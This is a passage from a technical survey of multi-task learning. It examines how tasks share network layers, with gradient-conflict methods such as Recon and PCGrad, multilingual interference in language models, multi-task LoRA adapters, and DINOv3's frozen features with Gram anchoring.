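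## Which layers tasks can share

A wider shared layer gives each task room for its own features. Splitting the network has a similar effect, because tasks share the layers before the split and have their own layers after it. Researchers can move the split to find out how many layers two tasks can share before performance falls.

### Words and musical genres

The neuroscientists Kell, Yamins and colleagues ran this test while building a model of human hearing in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (2018). They trained convolutional networks on two tasks, using two-second sound clips mixed with background noise. One task was to recognise which of 587 words a speaker said in the middle of a clip, and the other was to assign a clip of music to one of 41 genres.

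They first trained nearly 200 network designs on one task at a time, and the same design did best on both tasks. Seven of its 12 layers (five convolutional and two fully connected) had trainable weights. The other five pooled or normalised the output of the layer before. They then built seven two-task networks, each splitting before a different trainable layer. With the earliest split, the tasks shared nothing, and with the latest, they shared everything up to the classification layers.

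The network with fully separate pathways did better than the one that shared every layer up to classification. Networks that shared only a few early layers did almost as well as the one with separate pathways. Kell and colleagues split the pathways at the latest point that did not significantly reduce performance, after the third convolutional layer. The tasks therefore share seven of the 12 layers, but four of those only pool or normalise, so the tasks share three of the seven layers with learned weights.

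Performance may have fallen beyond that point because the network had fewer parameters. Kell and colleagues point out that fully separate pathways have nearly twice as many parameters as one network. Each extra shared layer removes some of them. A fairer test of sharing the fourth convolutional layer would compare two separate copies of it with one shared layer as large as both copies combined.

The team also froze the finished network and trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. Word and genre recognition improved from early layers to late ones. Speaker identification, which was not part of training, also improved, except in the last layer. The network could have discarded most information about the voice and still recognised words, so its later layers were more widely useful than training required. The frequency content of the sound became harder to recover from later layers,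 and the decline was steeper than in an untrained network of the same design, so training removed some of this information.

### Disabling units

A network that shares every layer can also divide its units between tasks during training. To look for this in a network trained on two tasks, researchers find the units in one layer whose removal most damages one task, such as face recognition. They disable those units together and test both tasks, then repeat this with the units that matter most for the other task. Each removal should hurt mainly one task if the features are partitioned, and both if the tasks use common features.

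In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues applied this method to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They found that it had separated into distinct systems for the two tasks, although nothing in its design treated faces differently from objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages did general visual processing and the final stages had components dedicated to faces. Networks trained on only one of the two tasks were poor at the other.

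Joint training doesn't always divide a network to the same degree. Other visual categories trained alongside objects separated from them less than faces did. The separation between the filters for depth estimation and those for its noisy copy also varied.

Disabling units is more direct than measuring losses, but it can still mislead. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) cites evidence that removing one part at a time may not be enough to establish causation. This applies even to double dissociations, in which removing one part impairs only the first task and removing another impairs only the second.

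This can happen, for example, in the linear network with two targets 60 degrees apart. If the layer has one unit along each target, disabling the first unit raises the first task's loss from 0 to 1 and leaves the second's at 0, so the tasks appear completely separate. If the layer instead has one unit halfway between the targets and one at right angles to it, the network makes the same predictions, but disabling the halfway unit raises both losses to 0.75, and disabling the other raises both to 0.25.

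A network with ReLU units can't rearrange its features so freely, so the separation that Dobs and colleagues found does show which units each task depends on in the trained network, though it doesn't show that performance would have been worse with shared features.

It also doesn't show that the two goals caused the separation, because the tasks used different images. A unit that responds to eyes will matter more for photographs of faces than for photographs of chairs, whatever the task. Other categories separated less, so using a different set of images isn't enough to produce the full effect. But photographs of faces may also differ more from most object photographs than photographs of those other categories do.

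Gupta and Dobs (2025) later varied the training goals more systematically. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, they trained networks on combinations of four tasks: identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. They found that pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in inanimate things, was more human-like when training included object categorisation, so the choice of tasks affected the features. However, they compared patterns of similarity between images, which don't show which units each task relies on.

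### Splitting the layers with the most conflict

Kell and colleagues moved one split through the network. *Recon*, published in 2023, instead uses gradient conflict to choose which layers to split, anywhere in the network. The method trains an ordinary joint network for a while and computes each task's gradient on each shared layer. At every step, a layer scores one point for each pair of tasks whose gradients on that layer have a cosine below a threshold S. The method then gives every task its own copy of the K layers with the most points and trains the new network from scratch.

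The idea came from a pilot study of gradient surgery. The team recorded the cosines between the tasks' gradients throughout training and counted those below a small negative threshold. The next table shows how much each method changed that count compared with plain joint training. The last column shows the change for plain joint training after the split.

| Dataset | Threshold | PCGrad | CAGrad | GradDrop | MGDA | Split layers |
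|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits | −0.01 | −3.7% | +0.1% | −7.0% | −7.8% | −69.8% |
| Cityscapes | −0.02 | +0.9% | −7.4% | +1.7% | −22.1% | −79.4% |
| NYUv2 | −0.04 | −3.4% | +1.9% | −3.3% | +8.0% | −84.4% |
| PASCAL-Context | −0.02 | −0.9% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +7.0% | −57.2% |

Gradient surgery barely changed how often these conflicts occurred, and sometimes made them more common. Surgery can work without making conflicts rarer, because the tasks' gradients can conflict again at the next step even if the last update harmed neither task.

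The thresholds are also very mild, since a cosine of −0.04 is an angle of about 92 degrees. Splitting layers had less effect on the share of cosines that were negative at all, which fell from about 44 to 41 per cent for clothing and digits and from about 40 to 26 per cent on Cityscapes.

Even so, performance improved on every dataset. The last two columns of this table give the average change relative to separate full-size networks.

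| Dataset | Shared weights made task-specific | Growth in network size | Plain joint training | With split layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits, 2 tasks | 1.42% | 1.4% | −0.94% | −0.33% |
| CelebA, 40 tasks | 1.46% | 57% | +0.55% | +1.92% |
| Cityscapes, 2 tasks | 12.77% | 14% | −79.32% | −12.63% |
| NYUv2, 3 tasks | 0.26% | 0.5% | +0.75% | +4.14% |
| PASCAL-Context, 4 tasks | 9.80% | 27% | −4.82% | −0.66% |

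The large drop on Cityscapes comes almost entirely from one measure, the relative depth error, which was 29.98 for a separate network, 116.00 after plain joint training and 43.18 with split layers. NYUv2 is a better test because splitting layers hardly enlarged the network. The mean error of surface normals there was 24.87 degrees for a separate network, 27.87 with joint training and 26.55 with split layers. Copying a quarter of one per cent of the shared weights therefore removed 44 per cent of the harm to normals, and a general lack of capacity is unlikely to explain that part.

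Splitting also helped networks that were already using gradient surgery. On clothing and digits, PCGrad's average rose from −1.04 to +0.04 per cent, which matches separate networks.

### Which layers had the most conflict

*Recon* reports how many layers it split but not which ones. For ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the reported sizes are enough to identify them. On CelebA, 39 extra copies of the 25 chosen layers added 24.77 megabytes, or about 166,500 weights per copy. The only set of 25 layers in a standard ResNet-18 that fits this figure has 166,464 weights and consists of all 20 normalisation layers and the first five convolutional layers.

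If so, each task had its own filters at the start of the network, and all the tasks shared the remaining 15 convolutional layers. Kell and colleagues chose the reverse arrangement, in which tasks share the early layers and have separate later ones.

These layers may have high conflict scores only because most of them are small. The cosine of two unrelated gradients with n components typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For a normalisation layer with 128 weights, that is about 0.09, so chance alone would take the cosine below −0.1, the threshold the team used for clothing and digits, about one time in eight. For the largest convolutional layers, with 2.4 million weights, it is less than 0.001, so chance would almost never produce a cosine that low. All 25 chosen layers are among the 27 smallest in the network.

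A preference for small layers would also explain why the choice of layers barely depended on the tasks. In ResNet-18, the method picked the same 25 layers for clothing and digits as for 40 attributes of faces. In SegNet, 38 of 40 layers matched between the NYUv2 and Cityscapes datasets, although in MTAN only 17 of 25 did. *Recon* presents this as an advantage, since one search can serve several datasets. But if the score measured which features the tasks conflict over, the method should pick different layers for different tasks.

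The improvement may therefore have little to do with conflict. A normalisation layer multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another. A task with its own copy of this layer can strengthen the channels it needs and suppress the rest, so different tasks can use different features from the same shared set. Each copy adds very few weights.

The paper compares its choice with other splits on clothing and digits. The next table gives test accuracy for these networks, all trained with CAGrad except the separate networks in the last row. The paper's labels for the first and last 25 layers appear to be swapped. The later layers of ResNet-18 hold most of its weights, so the table identifies the two groups by size.

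| Task-specific layers | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.47% | 88.85% | 42.81 |
| The 25 with the most conflict | 98.28% | 89.65% | 43.42 |
| The first 25 | 98.21% | 89.15% | 48.90 |
| The last 25 | 97.63% | 89.14% | 84.17 |
| 25 at random, three draws | 94.62–97.60% | 64.39–87.68% | 73–84 |
| All (separate networks) | 98.37% | 89.63% | 85.62 |

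Splitting the first 25 layers worked nearly as well as splitting the layers with the most conflict. On task 1, it also beat splitting the last 25, although the late split used far more weights. Each image contains both an item of clothing and a digit, so separate early filters may have helped each task ignore the other's object.

The random splits make a poor control. On task 2, all three did worse than the network with no split, and one scored only 64.39 per cent. Yet a network with split layers can do everything the unsplit one can by keeping the copies of each split layer identical. These runs must have trained or generalised badly for some other reason, so they don't show that choosing layers by conflict is what matters.

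*Recon* also offers a theorem, which states that one small step lowers the summed loss further with separate copies than with a shared layer. Its condition is

cos φ ‖gᵢ‖ < ‖gⱼ‖

for every pair of tasks in every split layer. Two gradients of equal length meet this condition at any angle above zero, even if they almost agree. The theorem therefore supports splitting nearly any layer, and it says nothing about performance on new data.

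### Splitting layers in transformers

More recently, Jeong and Yoon (2025) report in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* that turning shared weights into task-specific ones in this way makes transformers overfit and adds many parameters and much computation. They suggest that conflict in the shared weights may act as regularisation, which the split removes. A second unit similarly harmed the linear network with noisy answers.

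DTME-MTL changes a transformer's tokens, the vectors that represent patches of an image, and leaves the shared weights alone. In each layer, it finds the directions that account for most of the tokens' size and treats the rest as nearly unused. It then computes each task's gradient with respect to the tokens. If the gradients conflict in the main directions, each task gets its own scaling and shift of the shared tokens. If they conflict in the nearly unused directions, each task gets extra tokens of its own.

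Jeong and Yoon reason that a conflict in the main directions concerns features the pretrained network already has and only needs to adjust, while a conflict elsewhere requires new features. This is a plausible way to tell whether tasks can share a layer, although a direction that the tokens rarely use could still carry important information for one task. A task-specific normalisation layer also scales and shifts each channel, so DTME-MTL and the ResNet-18 split may both work partly because of this lightweight operation.

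The best place to split may also differ from task to task, so a single split for all tasks could suit some better than others. Jeong and Yoon, citing earlier research, say that semantic segmentation needs more capacity in deep layers, while low-level tasks such as predicting surface normals rely more on shallow ones.

A third option is to let information pass between tasks in only one direction. In *FISHER*, Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to segment a fish into parts, use those parts to predict traits such as fin shape, and use the traits to name the species. Their training procedure stops the species task's gradient from altering trait-specific features, and the trait task's gradient from altering segmentation-specific features. They report a 13.4 per cent improvement in accuracy on the rarest species over strong baselines.

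However, all three tasks still update the whole backbone, so the experiment can't show where in the backbone they need separate layers. The method also changes the segmentation head and the task weights, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Are early layers goal-neutral?

Early layers can serve several tasks simply because they discard little of the input. A sound recording is useful for every listening task, though no task shaped it. A layer that keeps most of the recording will also be useful for every task, provided the later layers can do the remaining work. The readouts from the hearing network fit this explanation, because frequency content was easiest to recover from the early layers and word recognition was weakest there. Sharing three trainable layers with little loss in performance therefore shows that those layers kept what both tasks needed, but not that both tasks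 used the same features in them.

Training did change the early layers, though. Kell and colleagues used each layer to predict how the human auditory cortex responds to 165 everyday sounds. Nearly every layer of the trained network predicted these responses better than the same layer of an untrained network. The untrained network still explained a substantial part of the responses, so some of a layer's predictive power comes from the network's design alone.

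The experiments on hearing and on faces can't settle whether the goals or the inputs caused the change, because both changed together. The network recognised words only in speech, genres only in music, and people only in photographs of faces. All natural sounds have some structure in common, as do all photographs, and early filters might adapt to that structure whatever the network has to predict.

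To separate the effects of goals and inputs, an experiment would have to vary the goal while keeping the inputs the same, and vary the inputs while keeping the goals as similar as possible. One could train four networks of the same design. Two would train on speech clips, one to recognise words and the other speakers, and two would train on music clips, one to recognise genres and the other instruments. One would then freeze the first three trainable layers of each network and train new later layers for each of the four tasks, which gives 16 combinations.

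If goals shape the early layers, the speaker network's front end should do worse at word recognition than the word network's, even though both learned from the same clips. If the inputs shape them, the speech front ends should work equally well for both speech tasks and less well for music. If neither matters much, all the front ends should do about equally well, and an untrained one would show how much of their performance comes from the network's design. Each task would also need a second network with a different random start, to show how much results vary when the goal and the clips stay the same.

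Four recognition tasks may still be too similar to test whether early layers are goal-neutral, since much of the same detail is unnecessary for all of them. A better test would add a task that depends on information recognition usually discards, such as identifying which microphone made the recording. If early layers worked as well for this task as for the others, they would be closer to goal-neutral than any in these experiments.

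Training both tasks on the same inputs would also improve the tests that disable units. If one network learned words and speakers from the same clips and its late layers still separated the two tasks, different inputs could not explain the separation. The face tasks that Gupta and Dobs used would allow a similar test, because a network can learn to detect and identify faces from the same photographs.

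## Many languages and tasks in one language model

A language model learns to predict words in text, and researchers can treat each language as a separate task. The vision networks had a head for every task, but a multilingual language model usually shares all its layers across languages. Only the text itself, or a marker in front of it, indicates the language. If languages need different features, adding more languages to a network of fixed size should worsen its performance on each one.

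*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes XLM-R, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words in text from 100 languages. With the model's size fixed, adding languages at first improved results on languages with little training text, but past a certain number, results got worse overall. The paper calls this trade-off the curse of multilinguality and reports that a larger network eases it.

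Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, found that interference hurt languages with little text as well as those with plenty. Researchers had thought it mainly hurt the latter. The paper also found that some parameters served particular languages, even though the languages shared as many parameters as possible during training, and suggested that these parameters might cause the interference. That would make sense in a small network, where a parameter that serves one language leaves less room for the others.

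### Interference in translation

Two years later, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, tested how the harm depends on network size. They used transformers with 12 layers and made them wider or narrower, which gave networks of 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters (without the table of word vectors). The data paired English with 15 other languages, from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. For each language, they compared the test loss of a multilingual network with that of a bilingual network of the same size:

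I = (L_bilingual − L_multilingual) / L_bilingual

A negative value is negative transfer, which they call interference.

One experiment used 15.2 million English–Spanish pairs and varied the amount of French, Czech, Russian and Chinese data. When Spanish made up a fifth of the total, interference was severe in the two smaller networks and absent in the 176-million-parameter network. The largest network did better on Spanish than its baseline. When there were only 3.8 million Spanish pairs, the largest network's loss was more than 10 per cent below the baseline's, even with 32 times as much data in other languages.

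The 176-million-parameter network trained on all the Spanish data gave nearly the same curve as the 44-million-parameter network trained on a quarter of it. Interference therefore depended on the network's size relative to the amount of data, which suggests that limited capacity was the cause.

The comparison puts the multilingual networks at a disadvantage. All the networks trained for up to 100,000 steps with the same batch size, so a network trained on 20 per cent Spanish data saw about a fifth as many Spanish examples as its baseline. But this was true at every network size, so it doesn't explain why widening the network removed the harm.

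Shaham and colleagues also kept the amount of other data fixed and divided it among one, four or 14 languages. Using more languages helped slightly when Spanish data were scarce and otherwise made little difference. This may be because the languages shared features, or because each of the 14 had less text to learn from and so needed less capacity. Similarity between languages had little effect once the focus language had its full data, but with only 118,000 Spanish pairs, French helped Spanish more than Chinese did.

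Translation into English suffered interference only in the smallest network. A likely reason is that these tasks all produce English and can share the features for writing it, whereas translation out of English requires the words and grammar of each target language.

How often training samples each language also matters. A language with a share p of the data is sampled in proportion to p^(1/T), where T is called the temperature. Czech has about 332 times as many pairs as Gujarati, so training samples it about 332 times as often at T = 1, 18 times as often at T = 2, and 3 times as often at T = 5, the usual setting at the time. In the two smaller networks, raising T helped languages with little data and hurt the others. In the two larger ones, values of 1 or 2 were often better for both groups than 5, so some of the interference in earlier work may have come from a poor choice of temperature.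 Changing the temperature reweights the task losses, and tuning fixed weights had also removed much of the apparent harm in the re-tests of gradient surgery.

### How much larger a model must be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost of adding languages to language models. They ran 774 training experiments on models of about 10 million to 8 billion parameters. One set of 120 runs used mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each. They fitted the loss on a language with the formula

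L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

The second term is the loss due to limited capacity. They estimated φ at 0.11, so this term grows as languages are added. The third term is the loss due to limited text. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less of its own text when the model is also trained on others.

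The most compute-efficient way to cover four times as many languages without increasing loss is to train a model with 1.4 times as many parameters on 2.74 times as much text. The other rows of this table use the same exponents for a doubling of the number of languages and for an increase from 4 to 50.

| Number of languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
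| × 2 | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | × 0.83 | × 2.0 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.7 | × 0.69 | × 3.8 |
| × 12.5 (4 to 50) | × 1.8 | × 6.3 | × 0.50 | × 11.6 |

Training compute grows almost as fast as the number of languages, as it would with a separate model for each language. Sharing one model therefore saves very little training compute, but it saves a lot of parameters.

This is evidence that the languages share features. If they divided the parameters equally and shared none, each would have N/K parameters, so φ would equal α, and four times as many languages would need a model four times as large. If they all used the same parameters without interfering with one another, φ would be 0 and the model would not have to grow. The reported growth implies that φ is about a quarter of α, which is much closer to full sharing. A model would also grow by a factor of 1.4 if 87 per cent of its parameters served every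 language and the other 13 per cent were divided into a separate part for each, though the formula doesn't show that real models divide in this way.

The parameter count N may also understate how much capacity added languages need, because in all these runs it includes a table of vectors for about 64,000 tokens from many languages. A model trained on a few languages leaves many of these vectors almost unused, so new languages can use them without increasing N. The table held about 91 per cent of the smallest model's roughly 9 million parameters, but only about 3 per cent of the largest model's. Another weakness is that only one mixture had 50 languages, and many of them had little text.

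Longpre and colleagues also tested how useful multilingual weights are as a starting point. They trained models on 420 languages and then continued training on one. At first these models did better than models trained on that language from scratch, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The multilingual weights therefore contained much that was useful for one language, but continued training did not fully adapt them to it. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why. The features may have been a compromise between languages, or long earlier training may have made the weights harder to change.

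### Which languages help each other

The 2025 experiments also measured transfer between pairs of languages, in models of 2 billion parameters. A monolingual model first reads d = 42 billion tokens of the target language. A bilingual model of the same size then reads equal amounts of the target and another language until it reaches the same loss. If it needs d_bi tokens in total, the score is

(2d − d_bi) / d

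A total of 84 billion tokens gives a score of 0, because 42 billion of them are in the target language, and 100 billion gives −0.38. The score is a fairer test of interference than stopping both models after the same number of steps, because it compares how much target-language text each model needed.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Taken at face value, these scores mean the bilingual models needed about 12 and 20 per cent more text in the target language than the monolingual ones. Some pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, did help each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

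Negative scores are compatible with the negative ψ in the formula. Going from one language to two at the same size reduces the loss due to limited text by about 3 per cent, but raises the loss due to limited capacity by about 8 per cent. The total loss can therefore rise or fall, depending on which limit matters more. Larger models had less interference, and their scores for the worst pairs were closer to zero.

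How much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11). Pairs with the same script and language family, such as French and Spanish, were exceptions and tended to have similar scores in both directions. Most of these scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models only for pairs of ten widely used languages and predicted the other scores from the effect of further training on one language at a time. The predictions worked well on held-out pairs of the ten, but that doesn't show they work for languages such as Urdu and Pashto, whose estimated scores were negative with every language they were paired with.

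### Gradients that seldom conflict

*PiKE* reports gradient measurements from two models with the same 36-layer design. One had 1 billion parameters and learned from web text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The other had 750 million parameters and a smaller vocabulary, and learned from six kinds of English text: web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news. Cosines between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1 and were higher for related languages such as English and German. Cosines between gradients from the six kinds of English text were mostly positive. In both models, cosines were highest at the start of training and then declined.

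Because the gradients conflict so little, gradient surgery barely changes them. In a smaller model with 270 million parameters, trained on English and Hindi, PCGrad gave about the same results as plain mixing.

The claim that conflict is rare also depends on how conflict is defined. *PiKE* counts a task as conflicting only if its gradient opposes the total gradient. Six equally long gradients could have a cosine of −0.1 between every pair, and none would oppose the total. Batch noise can also hide conflict.

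Mixing languages could still have hurt performance despite the lack of conflict. The next table gives the perplexity of the models with 1 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last row uses the paper's proposed adaptive method, which changes each language's share of the batch according to the size and noise of its gradient.

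| Training text | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 9.30 | 3.87 | 7.72 |
| English and Hindi in equal shares | 10.60 | 4.22 | – |
| All three in equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |
| All three with adaptive shares | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 |

Every language did worse in a mixture than alone. But all the models trained for 120,000 steps with the same batch size, so a model with three languages in equal shares was trained on only a third as much English as the English-only model. The worse results in the table could therefore come from interference, from having less text in each language, or from both. The adaptive shares brought English almost back to its single-language result and made German much worse, so the amount of text probably explains much of the gap.

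Mixing kinds of English text had a clearer benefit. Across four question-answering tests, the 750-million-parameter model trained on equal shares of all six kinds averaged 46.4 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for the best model trained on a single kind. But the mixed model was worse at predicting text, with an average perplexity of 12.77, compared with 11.10 for the six separate models on their own kinds. It was trained on only a sixth as much of each kind, so it could be worse at predicting every one and still learn a combination more useful for answering questions.

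### What a right angle can mean

Partitioned features would produce gradients at right angles. If English uses one set of units and Hindi another, each language's gradient is zero on the other's weights, so the inner product of the two gradients is zero.

But gradients can also be orthogonal when languages share features. Suppose one unit represents the concept of a dog. It receives one input from the English word "dog" and another from the Hindi word "kuttā", and later layers use its output for both languages. Training on a sentence in each language changes only the weight on that language's input, so the English and Hindi gradients on these two weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero. Disabling the unit would still harm performance in both languages.

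Two tasks' gradients can have a cosine of zero even when they conflict on some weights, because agreement on other weights can cancel the conflict. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree on the first weight and conflict on the second. In a model with a billion weights, two random gradients would typically have a cosine of only about 0.00003 in magnitude, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence of how the tasks are related.

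The decline in gradient agreement during training is also hard to interpret. The model may start with features shared across languages and later develop separate ones. It may instead keep the shared features but learn them so well that they no longer contribute much to the gradient, which then comes mainly from errors specific to each language. The increase in model size needed to add languages is better evidence of sharing than the gradients are, because the required size would rise much faster if each language had its own features.

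### Less room in a small adapter

The models in *PiKE* could change all their weights for every language. Fine-tuning a finished model often leaves much less freedom. In LoRA, which the rank experiments used to vary capacity, the correction to a fixed weight matrix W₀ is the product of two small matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B turns them into a change in the output. A layer of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, has 768-by-768 matrices, each with 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B together have only 12,288 weights for each matrix. The correction can respond to only eight independent directions in the input and change the output in only eight. Tasks that need different directions have to compete for them, like the two targets that shared one unit in the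 linear network. The tasks also share B, so the same input receives the same correction whatever the task.

In *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this restriction makes conflict more frequent and severe. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions have the same meaning, and whether a sentence is positive or negative. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, applies a projection like PCGrad's to A and B separately. The table gives the scores at rank 8, using a combined measure of precision and recall for the second task and accuracy for the others.

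| Adapter | Inference | Same question | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each task | 87.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| One shared adapter, plain sum | 85.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
| One shared adapter, Ortho-LoRA | 87.1 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 89.6 |

Sharing one adapter lowered every score, by 1.5 points on average. Ortho-LoRA recovered 1.2 of those points, or 80 per cent of the loss. The abstract gives the figure as 95 per cent, which doesn't match the paper's results. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The sentiment task has only 872 validation sentences, so its drop of 1.4 points amounts to about 12 sentences.

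The three separate adapters also had three times as many parameters as the shared one. Raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 32 increased its average score from 87.8 to 89.2, so limited capacity probably caused part of the harm. But at rank 32 it had more parameters than the three rank-8 adapters combined and still scored 0.7 points lower than they did. Ortho-LoRA at rank 32 scored 89.9, the same as the separate rank-8 adapters, though those might also have improved at rank 32. In Khan's experiment with eight language tasks, however, raising the rank of a shared correction made almost no difference.

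The gain at a fixed rank suggests that the adapter could represent a better solution than plain training found. It doesn't show that removing conflict was responsible, because Yang and colleagues report no gradient cosines and no search over task weights or step sizes for the plain sum. Unlike PCGrad, their printed procedure replaces each gradient as soon as it is projected and compares later gradients with the altered version. For the earlier pair (1, 0) and (−1, 2), projecting the first gradient gives (0.8, 0.4), which no longer conflicts with the second. The procedure therefore leaves the second gradient unchanged, and the sum is (−0.2, 2.4), which slightly raises the first task's loss. If the code follows the printed steps, it lacks PCGrad's guarantee for two tasks.

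They also interpret conflict in A as disagreement over which features to extract and conflict in B as disagreement over how to use them, but the matrices don't separate the two so cleanly. As with the shared units of a linear network, one can mix the eight numbers that A passes to B and undo the mixing in B without changing any prediction, but this can change the gradient cosines in both matrices.

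Even without projection, the shared adapter came within 1.5 points of the separate ones. Most of what the three tasks required was therefore either already in RoBERTa's fixed weights or learnable with one small shared adapter. Training only new heads on the unmodified model would show how much was already in the weights.

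## Frozen features trained for none of the tasks they serve

A standard test in computer vision is to freeze a backbone trained without labels for the later tasks and fit a separate head for each task. Fitting one task then cannot change the features that the others use. Studies of transfer affinity also reuse frozen features, but their backbones were trained on another labelled task.

### What the gap measures

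The test compares the frozen backbone and its head with a network specialised for the task. If the two are similar in size, the performance gap between them is an upper limit on the loss due to the frozen features, because a better head might close part of the gap.

A small performance gap between a frozen backbone and a specialised network can be misleading. A head with hundreds of millions of weights can compute new features of its own, and a very large backbone may match the specialised network only because it is larger. The cleanest comparison would use the same backbone twice, once frozen and once fine-tuned, with the same head and data.

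### How DINOv3 learns without labels

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters. The model is trained by self-supervision, meaning the targets come from the images themselves. A student network learns to match a teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

The image-level loss trains the student to produce, from one crop of a picture, the same summary that the teacher produces from a different crop. The patch-level loss trains the student to predict the teacher's features for patches that are hidden from the student. A smaller third term keeps the summaries of different images spread out. The two main losses have separate heads, and later tasks use the backbone below those heads. DINOv3 therefore has several objectives that share one backbone, although none of them uses labels.

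Most of the images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. An automatic procedure selected 1.689 billion of them to cover visual concepts evenly. Siméoni and colleagues added pictures that resembled those in seed datasets, along with several public datasets. One training batch in ten contained only pictures from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset.

### Frozen DINOv3 against specialised systems

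With a linear head, frozen DINOv3 reached a segmentation overlap of 55.9 per cent on ADE20k, a dataset with 150 categories. Its predecessor, DINOv2, reached 49.5 per cent, and the best fine-tuned system reached 63.0. With a much larger head, frozen DINOv3 also reached 63.0. Most of its gap with the fine-tuned system therefore didn't come from information missing from the features, although the larger head also had extra training data and higher-resolution images.

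The next table compares frozen DINOv3, with a larger head for each task, with the best fine-tuned system that Siméoni and colleagues list.

| Task and dataset | Measure | Frozen DINOv3 | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, COCO | Average precision (higher is better) | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | Overlap, % (higher is better) | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | Overlap, % (higher is better) | 86.7 | 87.0 |
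| Depth, NYUv2 | Relative error, % (lower is better) | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Depth, KITTI | Relative error, % (lower is better) | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Depth, DIODE | Relative error, % (lower is better) | 25.6 | 18.2 |

The paper gives head sizes for two results, of which the detection result is more convincing. The detection head has 100 million weights, about 1.5 per cent as many as the backbone. The segmentation head has 927 million, nearly as many as the entire backbone of a rival model, so it could compute many features itself.

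DINOv3 also has the advantage of size in all these comparisons. The fine-tuned system that came closest in detection has a backbone of 1.9 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare frozen DINOv3 with a fine-tuned copy on these tasks, so fine-tuning might improve the features considerably. But the results show that a single set of frozen weights can match several specialised systems at once. The joint networks in the earlier experiments weren't compared with specialised systems this strong.

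A linear head on DINOv3 reached 88.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet classification. The best frozen backbone trained on images with captions reached 89.3 per cent. A 22-billion-parameter network trained on labelled images reached 89.5 per cent, under a slightly different test procedure.

### Local detail fades in long training

DINOv3's classification accuracy kept rising during training, but its segmentation performance peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell, in the 6.7-billion-parameter model to below its early level. Each patch's features grew more similar to the summary of the whole image and so less specific to the patch's location. Siméoni and colleagues report that the image-level loss came to dominate the patch-level loss.

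Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a loss that compares the network with an earlier checkpoint of itself:

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current network's feature vector for one patch, scaled to length 1. The product X_S X_Sᵀ therefore contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in the image. X_G holds the checkpoint's features, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. If two patches of a dog had a similarity of 0.9 at the checkpoint, the loss pulls their similarity back towards 0.9. The features themselves can still change, for example by all rotating together, which leaves every similarity the same.

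The team applied this loss only after a million steps, using a checkpoint from step 200,000. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. In their comparison, overlap on ADE20k rose from 50.3 to 53.6 per cent, and to 55.7 per cent when the checkpoint processed images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent.

The backbone therefore had room for both kinds of feature, but the original training had not kept both. The problem also appeared mainly in models with more than 300 million parameters, whereas a lack of capacity should hurt small models most. Similarly, gradient surgery recovered some performance by changing the updates, without enlarging the network.

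*HERO* (2026) later applied the method to microscope images of tissue, using a checkpoint from before its own local features began to degrade. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of local information, the appearance of a patch and the correspondence between patches that show the same point in different views. Anchoring to a checkpoint from DINO, an earlier self-supervised method, greatly improved correspondence in a smaller transformer, with mixed effects on appearance. In a larger one, it made appearance easier to recover from deep layers but did not consistently improve correspondence. A loss that restores segmentation performance may therefore fail to restore other local information.

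### Different depths for different tasks

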